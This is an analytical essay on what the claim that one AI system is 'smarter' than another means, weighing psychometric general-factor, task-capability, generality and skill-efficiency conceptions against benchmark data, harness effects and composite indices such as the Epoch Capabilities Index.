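# Which conception of intelligence should "smarter" refer to when AI systems are compared?

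## What a claim that one AI system is smarter than another asserts

A comparative claim about artificial intelligence (AI) has the form "system A is smarter than system B" or "system A is more intelligent than system B". Companies make such claims when they release products, journalists repeat them, and many arguments about the risks and benefits of AI start from them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* presented the company's new model as the most intelligent in the world and, beside that description, listed its records on tests of mathematics, computer use and software engineering. Such a superlative combines many comparative claims, one for each rival model.

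Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of intelligence, and which system is smartest can depend on the account used. Someone who accepts that A is smarter than B may therefore not know what they have accepted. Clarifying the claim requires a few tools from the philosophy of language and the theory of measurement, which philosophers mostly developed by studying simpler words such as "tall", "healthy" and "warm".

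### Concept, conception and referent

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it to explain how people who disagree about justice can still be arguing about the same thing. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, traces this distinction through Rawls and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Justice, concept of* (2015) quotes a passage in which Rawls says that people with different conceptions can all agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

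We can draw the same distinction for intelligence. The everyday concept has something to do with solving problems, learning and coping with the unfamiliar, while a conception is a specific account of what intelligence consists in. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction holds up. Bosworth argues in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?* that every attempt to identify a "concept" that unites the rival conceptions backfires. If that is right, people with different accounts of intelligence may share little more than the word. But we can still distinguish the loose everyday notion from the exact proposals for replacing it without assuming that those proposals have a common core.

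A comparative claim refers to a relation between two things, and it is true if that relation holds. For "Ann is taller than Bob", the relation is easy to name because it is just that Ann's height exceeds Bob's. The relation is harder to name for "healthier". D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, point out that whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on how they compare in several respects, including cardiovascular health, musculoskeletal health and freedom from disease. Combining those separate orderings into one overall ordering requires a function called an aggregation rule. Two people who agree on every medical fact about Suzy and Bill can disagree about who is healthier because they weigh the respects differently.

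"Smarter" seems to be more like "healthier", which depends on several things, than "taller", which depends on one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik notes that being good at one cognitive ability can even mean being worse at another. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons plan badly. Still, "smarter" might have several meanings, each about a single ability, rather than one meaning that combines them. The linguist Christopher Kennedy takes this view of "large" when it describes cities, where it can mean large in population or large in sprawl. If "smarter" works the same way, two people who disagree about which AI system is smarter might both be right, each on a different scale. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that "large" can also depend on population and sprawl together,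 and it seems possible that "smarter" can likewise depend on several abilities together.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether we compare two AI agents or two people, since otherwise one name would cover two concepts. Chen concedes that scientists accept this with other words, such as "complexity", which means different things for an algorithm and a neural network.

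### Comparing without a threshold

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap sorted non-logical concepts into three kinds, which *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) lists in order of increasing precision. A classificatory concept puts things into classes ("warm"), a comparative concept orders them ("warmer than"), and a quantitative concept assigns them numbers ("25 degrees centigrade"). Chen places "more intelligent" among the comparative concepts, next to "warmer", and IQ among the quantitative ones.

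A claim that A is smarter than B needs only a comparative concept of intelligence. People can tell which of two cups of tea is warmer without a thermometer or a rule for how hot tea must be to count as warm. D'Ambrosio and Hedden review the two main theories of such adjectives, and both support this point. On the degree-theoretic approach, an adjective maps each thing to a degree on a scale. "Taller" compares two degrees, and only the plain form, "tall", requires a threshold. The delineation approach starts from the plain form. It considers every admissible way of drawing the line between healthy and unhealthy, and counts x as at least as healthy as y when no such line puts y among the healthy and leaves x out. Because this comparison considers all the admissible lines, it doesn't require choosing one.

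This matters because the best-known dispute about AI and intelligence is over a threshold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence, and Scientific American found little agreement on anything more exact. OpenAI's charter ties the term to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yet the company did not officially call the model AGI, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* noted. OpenAI could leave that question open without contradicting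 its claim that Astra was more intelligent than its rivals. An agreed threshold also would not help to rank two systems on the same side of it.

A full definition of intelligence may be just as unnecessary. Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that a concept needs explication only when it is too inexact for the purpose at hand. Justus reports that Carnap also allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate quantitative version, in which case the sensible aim is a useful comparative or classificatory one. So the everyday concept is enough if A does better than B in everything that anyone cares to count. If A leads in some respects and trails in others, ranking the two requires a conception of intelligence.

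### What kind of ordering "smarter" gives

Three properties of orderings come up repeatedly in disputes about comparative claims.

- Transitivity: if A is ahead of B, and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C. "Taller than" works this way.
- Completeness: for any two things, the first is at least as F as the second or the second is at least as F as the first. Any two people stand in some such relation of height.
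- Dominance: one thing is at least as good as another in every respect considered and better in at least one. If Suzy's heart is stronger than Bill's and they match in everything else, Suzy dominates Bill in health.

Transitivity is the least troublesome of these, but it does not hold for approximate equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points this out. If three models are ranked by score, each neighboring pair can be within the margin of error while the first is clearly ahead of the last. A chain of "about as smart as" comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the models at its two ends are about equally smart.

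Completeness is disputed. Suppose that x has a great heart and poor joints, and y the reverse. On the delineation approach, neither is at least as healthy as the other, so the ordering has a gap. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this apparent gap is vagueness. On their view, one of the two is at least as healthy as the other, but it may be indeterminate which. They imagine a long row of Suzys, all with somewhat worse joints than Bill, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is not as healthy as Bill and the last is, but there is no clear cutoff between them. When AI systems A and B have mixed records, the choice between these views affects the logic of the comparison more than the practice, because on either view the facts about A and B don't support a flat assertion that A is smarter.

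Dominance avoids the problem because it needs no weights, and any reasonable aggregation rule will rank the dominant system higher. But it can't rank two systems when each leads in some respect. It also depends on which respects are compared, since A no longer dominates B once a respect in which B leads is added.

An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more, not how much more. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, because the steps from 1 to 10 are not equal steps in hardness. An interval scale also makes differences comparable. On the Celsius scale, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. The distinction comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by which transformations of the numbers lose no information. Any transformation that preserves order is harmless on an ordinal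 scale, but an interval scale allows only those of the form x′ = ax + b, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The claim "A is smarter than B" requires only an ordinal scale. "The gap between A and B has doubled" requires an interval scale, and "A is twice as smart as B" requires a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence.

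When scores are averaged, the choice of scale can determine which system ranks higher. If system A scores 10 on one test and 50 on another, while B scores 25 and 30, A has the higher average, 30 to 27.5. Taking the square root of every score preserves their order but gives B the higher average, about 5.24 to 5.12. If the scores are merely ordinal, they give no reason to prefer one average over the other. Stevens did not want to prohibit averages of ordinal scores, because they often lead to useful results, but he advised caution about conclusions drawn from them.

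### Four conceptions of intelligence

Four conceptions are the main candidates for what "smarter" could mean. They differ first of all in what they count as an achievement.

- The psychometric conception: intelligence is the general factor that accounts for correlated scores across many tests in a population. Its unit of achievement is a standing within that population on whatever the tests have in common.
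- The task-capability conception: intelligence is how well a system performs over a chosen body of tasks. Its unit is the task done to a given standard, however the system came to be able to do it.
- The generality conception: intelligence is weighted average success across all computable environments, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it. Its unit is reward earned in an environment, where an environment is anything a program could simulate that responds to what the system does.
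- The skill-efficiency conception: intelligence is how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to acquire new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet defines it. Its unit is a new skill set against what it cost to learn, which is why the ARC-AGI tests, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), come with public training tasks that expose test-takers to all the basic knowledge they will need.

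When a system solves a hard logic puzzle, the solution counts in full under the task-capability conception. Under the skill-efficiency conception, it counts for little if the system had practiced on a million similar puzzles. A psychometrician would want to know how scores on such puzzles correlate with scores on other tests across many test-takers. Legg and Hutter would treat the puzzle as one environment among infinitely many. There are other candidates. Chen, for example, reviews six definitions and defends an account based on prediction.

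### What counts as the system

Ranking two AI systems under any conception of intelligence requires first specifying what the two systems are. The name of an AI product usually doesn't settle this. A user interacts with a particular version of a model, running at some level of reasoning effort (how much computation it uses before it answers), with or without tools such as a web browser. The model runs inside a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that supplies its inputs and determines what it can carry forward from one step to the next.

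The harness alone can change a score by more than 30 points. ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets the model keep notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning between steps. Reasoning effort mattered less. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with effort set to none, 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the first.

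The figures that spread in the press, including in TNW, were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so it still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from about 92 points to 55. Even a shared harness may be unfair. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* traced much of Sol's confusion on the test to harness settings, one of which discarded all the model's private reasoning after every move.

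Product names can also cover more than one model. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 hands certain requests about biology, chemistry and computer security to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is therefore no smarter than Fable 5 if the comparison is between their underlying models, but if it is between the products, Mythos 5 may be considerably smarter on a question about dangerous chemistry.

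This ambiguity comes from the names of the systems, not from the word "smarter". Similarly, if Suzy is taller than Bill only when her hair counts as part of her, it can be unclear whether she is taller. D'Ambrosio and Hedden attribute this to the name "Suzy", which does not settle whether her hair is included. The name "GPT-6 Astra" likewise does not settle which version, effort, tools and harness are meant, so the comparison needs to specify them. Someone choosing a product may want to compare each system in its own best harness, while someone studying the models will more likely want the harness held fixed.

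Once the systems are specified, we still have to choose a conception of intelligence, which raises three questions. First, is one of the four conceptions better than the others, by Carnap's criteria for a good explication or by some other standard? Second, if none is, can an aggregation rule combine them into a single ordering, given that Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, rules out many of the obvious rules? Third, what would make any conception, or any combination of them, what people actually mean when they call one system smarter, rather than a proposal about what they should mean?

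## The psychometric conception and the general factor

The psychometric conception begins with a pattern in test scores rather than an idea of what intelligence is. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold when every test in a battery correlates positively with every other. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for the pattern. On this conception, A is smarter than B if A stands higher on g.

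Researchers apply the idea to AI by treating models as the test-takers and using benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, as the tests.

### How to extract a general factor

The data form a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each test. Suppose five models, A to E, take tests of mathematics, coding and reading. A sixth model, F, will join them later.

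| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Factor score among five | Factor score among six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 1.66 | 0.51 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 40 | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 30 | −1.94 | −2.01 |
| E | 30 | 40 | 50 | −1.38 | −1.39 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 80 | – | 2.98 |

The calculation for the first five models has four steps.

1. Standardize the scores. Subtract each test's average (50 on all three) and divide by its standard deviation (14.1). Model B's scores of 60, 70 and 40 become 0.71, 1.41 and −0.71.
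2. Correlate each pair of tests across the models. Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, and reading correlates at 0.3 with each of them. All three correlations are positive, so there is a positive manifold.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The weights, or loadings, are 0.65 for mathematics, 0.65 for coding and 0.40 for reading, which gets less because it correlates less with the others. In matrix terms, they form the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, with an eigenvalue of 1.98. Each standardized test has a variance of 1, so the component captures 1.98 out of 3, or 66%.
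4. Project each model onto the component by multiplying its standardized scores by the loadings and adding up. Model B gets 0.46 + 0.92 − 0.28 = 1.10.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines the general factor and a model's score on it this way. The resulting order is complete and transitive, since every model gets a single number. It also respects dominance as long as all the loadings are positive. B and C have the same plain average, 56.7, but B ranks higher because it leads in mathematics and coding, which have the larger loadings. A score of zero is only the average of this group, so the scores can't support a claim that one model is twice as smart as another.

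A principal component only summarizes the data. Factor analysis, which psychologists often prefer, starts from a hypothesis about what produced the data: a score on test i equals αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is a hidden factor, λᵢ is the test's loading on it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. This hypothesis implies a certain pattern of correlations, so data can contradict it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise calls latent factors testable and principal components untestable.

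### The factor and the ability behind it

A factor model that fits well doesn't show that one ability produced the scores. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity in a battery of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of psychological g as mental energy, and others have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain. Rival theories accept that the tests correlate but deny that a single capacity is the reason. On Godfrey Thomson's account, each test draws on many small processes, and tests correlate because they share some of those processes. On the mutualist account, abilities that start out separate become correlated because they help each other to develop.

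The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, denied that it was a psychological process. His reasoning, as Gignac and Szodorai explain it, was that g, unlike memory, can't be studied in one person because it appears only in differences between people. They also cite a study in which Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people the same nine tests on 100 occasions. Even within one person, scores on different tests tended to rise and fall together, though the correlations were weaker than those between people.

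*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, draws a parallel distinction for AI. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities that each require their own work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Both explanations predict roughly the same benchmark scores. A positive manifold among AI models could therefore exist without a general ability for "smarter" to refer to.

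### The evidence from AI models

AI models show a positive manifold, and a stronger one than people do. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected scores for 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face and cut the sample to 591 that seemed reasonably distinct. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical of people.

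Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from human psychology beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. That model gave no interpretable solution, and a model with only a single factor fit poorly. The model that fit had a general factor and one factor for reading and knowledge, but only after they had seen the data did they add its three links between pairs of tests. The evidence for a strong general factor is therefore better than the evidence for any particular structure beneath it.

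Ilić and Gignac also declined to call the factor intelligence. Gignac defines intelligence as the capacity to solve novel problems, whereas achievement comes from instruction and practice. Much of the tested material may have been in the language models' training data, so Ilić and Gignac chose the neutral label "artificial general ability" and left open whether the factor was intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai think current evidence favors achievement.

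Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

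Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. He looked for the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% were available, so most of his analyses use four or five benchmarks. With five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all of them, the first component captured 90% of the variance. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of these models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o 86, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 tied at 100.

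Krakauer split the models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for the 2023–24 models to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group has only four models, too few for a significance test. A fall from 92% to 77% between two slightly earlier groups, on five benchmarks, is better supported, though each group has only seven models. Part of the fall may come from the tests, since a benchmark no longer separates models when most of them score near the maximum.

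Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialization. After he removed the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as trade-offs between abilities. However, when five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the first component forces what remains of each model's scores to sum to nearly zero. This alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

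Epoch AI found a weaker general factor in a wider set of tests. It analyzed the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score built from 39 benchmarks, and the first component captured about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component, which was on the border of statistical significance, if they were good at agentic tasks (long tasks carried out with software tools) and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Epoch AI took it as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Two models with the same general factor score can differ a good deal in Claudiness.

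### Scoring AI by human psychometrics

One could also start from the abilities that psychologists have already found in people, instead of extracting a factor from AI scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on a century of factor analyses, places general intelligence above a layer of broad abilities and a larger layer of narrow ones. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took ten broad abilities from this theory, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weighted each at 10%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

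GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so the choice of weights doesn't affect which model ranks higher. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many, and they warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting scores on all ten abilities.

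Their total is not a general factor score, because the equal weights ignore how the abilities correlate. One advantage is that a model's total stays the same when another model is released. But ignoring the correlations also brings the proposal close to the task-capability conception, with a list of tasks taken from human psychology.

Human categories may also be a poor guide to how AI abilities divide up. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. They tried to predict how an unseen family of models would do on each task. Predictions from the family's results on other tasks in the same group were not reliably better than predictions using random groups of the same sizes. The text versions omit the timing and pictures of the original tasks, so the human groupings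 may work better in a fuller test.

Gignac and Szodorai want AI research to adopt the standards of psychometrics as well as its categories. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to use computational algorithms to complete a novel, standardized task whose answers graders can check objectively. Each condition addresses a problem with current benchmarks. A standardized task has the same instructions and procedure for every test-taker, which would rule out comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. Scores should also be reliable, meaning consistent, and valid, meaning that they reflect the intended attribute. Part of the case for validity in people is that g predicts success at school and work. Gignac and Szodorai admit that it is hard to choose suitable outcomes for AI scores to predict, because AI has such diverse uses.

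Gignac and Szodorai put most weight on novelty. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practiced for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82, but other research found that training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. A high score after so much practice is evidence of expertise in remembering digits, but poor evidence of a better memory overall. Gignac and Szodorai think the scores of AI systems trained on test questions deserve the same suspicion.

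### How the other models affect the ranking

If "smarter" refers to standing on the general factor, the truth of a comparison can depend on models that it doesn't mention. Model F in the table, which scores 100 in mathematics, 100 in coding and 80 in reading, is an example. Adding F to the sample raises reading's correlation with the other two tests from 0.3 to 0.67, and its loading from 0.40 to 0.53. F also spreads out the scores in mathematics and coding, so a 10-point lead there counts for less. B is ahead of C among the first five models, but C is ahead of B once F is added, even though both models' answers are the same as before.

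Real data are sensitive in the same way, though not always to the same degree. Adding DeepSeek V3 to Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. In the four-benchmark version, which leaves out graduate-level science questions, no model turned it by more than 0.57 degrees. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

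The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates models on 18 predefined abilities, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary between models. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, therefore never appears as a factor. If all current models understood grammar perfectly, grammar would contribute nothing to the general factor, however much their intelligence depended on it.

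The standard psychometric remedy is to calibrate a test on a defined sample and then hold the calibration fixed. If we kept the averages, standard deviations and loadings from the first five models, B would stay ahead of C no matter how many models came later. This works well for people because, as the ADeLe Team notes, the structure of human abilities is very stable. But AI models change with every generation, and nobody has settled which of them make up a representative sample. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. Any fixed sample would give a stable order, but the order could differ from one sample to another.

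A defender of g can also reply that the factor score is only an estimate of the ability. If we inferred people's heights from their clothing sizes, our estimates would vary with the sample, but their heights would not. This reply gives "smarter" a stable referent if, as in the deep explanation, there is a single ability to estimate. If the contingent explanation is right, there is no such ability, and under the psychometric conception "smarter" can refer only to the sample-dependent score.

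The choice of tests raises a similar problem. Ilić and Gignac concede that their tests were mostly verbal and omitted spatial ability and processing speed, which may have inflated their factor. They reply that verbal tests given to people correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average, below the 0.73 they found for models. Krakauer cites stronger evidence from human research, where general factors from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95. A result like that for AI would show that the choice of tests hardly matters, but Krakauer, Epoch AI, and Ilić and Gignac each drew their factor from a single pool of benchmarks.

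Even a dominant factor may not determine which model ranks first. Sha and Zhao studied a leaderboard of six benchmarks on which the first component explained 76% of the variance. When they weighted the benchmarks at random, the top-ranked model changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. Strong correlations across thousands of models come largely from the gap between weak models and strong ones, but a claim like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra concerns the few at the top.

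### Models that improve together

Statistical inference about a population usually assumes that its members are independent draws, but AI models are not. According to Krakauer, this is because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and work toward benchmarks they already know. In a sample that covers several years, the newer models do better than the older ones on every test. This produces high correlations between test scores even if the underlying abilities are unrelated, just as F raised the correlations in the example.

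Two parts of this objection have good answers. To control for release date, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and analyzed only how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. To control for near-copies, Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis on samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, using increasingly strict rules for what counted as a distinct model, and got very similar results.

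Neither answer deals with the computing power used in training, which is a plausible common cause. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the first component of a leaderboard's scores rises clearly with compute, while the second and third stay almost flat. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlated benchmarks may be measuring little more than compute. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but compute also depends on the amount of training data.

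A psychometrician can accept a common cause. Theorists have long tried to explain human g by the number or efficiency of neurons, and compute could have a similar role in AI. But more compute could raise a model's scores by improving one general ability or many separate ones, and either would produce the same correlation.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in different systems

Sühr and colleagues compare giving an intelligence test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They require measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores don't indicate equal levels of the trait.

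In tests by Hou and colleagues, people and AI models did worse under the same conditions, but their errors differed enough to suggest that the tasks don't test the same thing in each. In the Stroop task, which requires naming a color while ignoring a conflicting color word, human accuracy fell from 98% without conflict to 93% with it, while the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%. In a memory task, models wrongly reported a match on 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, against 7% for people, even though the earlier letters stayed visible to the models.

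This objection weakens comparisons between AI and people more than comparisons between two AI systems. Ilić and Gignac extracted their factor from the models' own scores, so they did not have to assume that it was human g. But invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that a developer could raise a model's average by training it further on legal questions, and that it would be absurd to call this an increase in general intelligence. They accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, particularly models trained on the same data, but deny that a ranking measures intelligence.

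Gignac and Szodorai would use tasks that are new to every system, but these are hard to find for models whose training data are secret. Epoch AI would like to test whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlates with the general factor, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it trained on. AI does allow experiments that would be impossible on people. Gignac and Szodorai propose varying a system's processing speed and efficiency and observing how the correlations between its abilities change. This would directly test whether a shared mechanism produces those correlations.

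## The task-capability conception and composite benchmark scores

Under the task-capability conception, two systems are compared by how well they perform on a chosen set of tasks, so the comparison doesn't require an ability behind the scores. Adding model F to the sample reversed the order of B and C on the general factor, but it could not have changed which of them solved more problems on a given test.

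Public claims about AI progress mostly rely on this conception. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, then lists things the new models have done, such as solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Other people can check many such claims by running the tasks themselves. The conception also suits customers, who pay for AI systems to get tasks done.

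### Tasks, weights and conditions

No system has a single level of performance across tasks in general. If sᵢ is a system's score on task i and wᵢ is the weight of that task, its overall performance is the weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ. Each score also depends on the time, money and tools available. Unless A dominates B, "A is better at tasks than B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, weights and conditions.

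The choice of tasks can reverse the order of two leading models, so a programmer and a mathematician could reasonably disagree about which is smarter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full set of benchmarks, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks.

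People also choose tasks for different purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues criticize other broad benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of the economy, and leave out government and real estate because they want to track AI where they expect it to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark despite doing badly at software engineering. A government department choosing a model would have good reason to want different tasks.

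An index can change its tasks without changing its name. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), press comparisons used scores from an outdated version of a leading independent index, on which Fable 5.1 beat Astra 66 to 61. On the version current in September 2026, the two models were tied at 53.

Conditions matter most when a better score takes more time or money. Claude Fable 5.2 led another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. But O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to begin its output. A ranking that allowed five minutes per task might look very different. When one model is both faster and more accurate, the two can be ranked without deciding how much a minute is worth. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use,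 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difficulty of the tasks also affects how far apart two models seem. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If both models do nearly all the easy tasks well, only hard tasks can show a difference between them.

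### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single benchmark has a limited range. Very weak models all score near zero on it and very strong ones near 100%, so it can't rank the models at either end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, proposed a way to join many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The central equation is

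score = σ(α(C − D))

where:

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives an example in which one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. If the slope α is 1, the first model's capability is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the second's is about 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The models are then about 3 units apart, but if α were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart.

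The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose a third model scores 50% on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, with a different difficulty but also a slope of 1, the third model scores 73% and a fourth scores 27%. The first model is 2 units above the third, and the third is 2 units above the fourth, so the first is 4 units above the fourth. In practice nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the available scores.

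The fit does not determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 3 units in the example are therefore not 3 points on the published index, and the index has no meaningful zero.

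The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to build ability tests. In those models, C is a person's ability and each item is a single question. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, which leaves it with little data. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. A human ability test may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people.

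Although the index uses psychometric methods, someone who accepts the task-capability conception can use it without believing in a general ability. They can read C as a summary of how well a model does on the benchmarks. But unlike plain scores, C depends partly on other models' results. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, and warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed.

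The index also weights benchmarks by how informative they are about capability. Someone who cares about a particular kind of work would choose weights for a different reason. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can be very capable in its domain and still get a low ECI.

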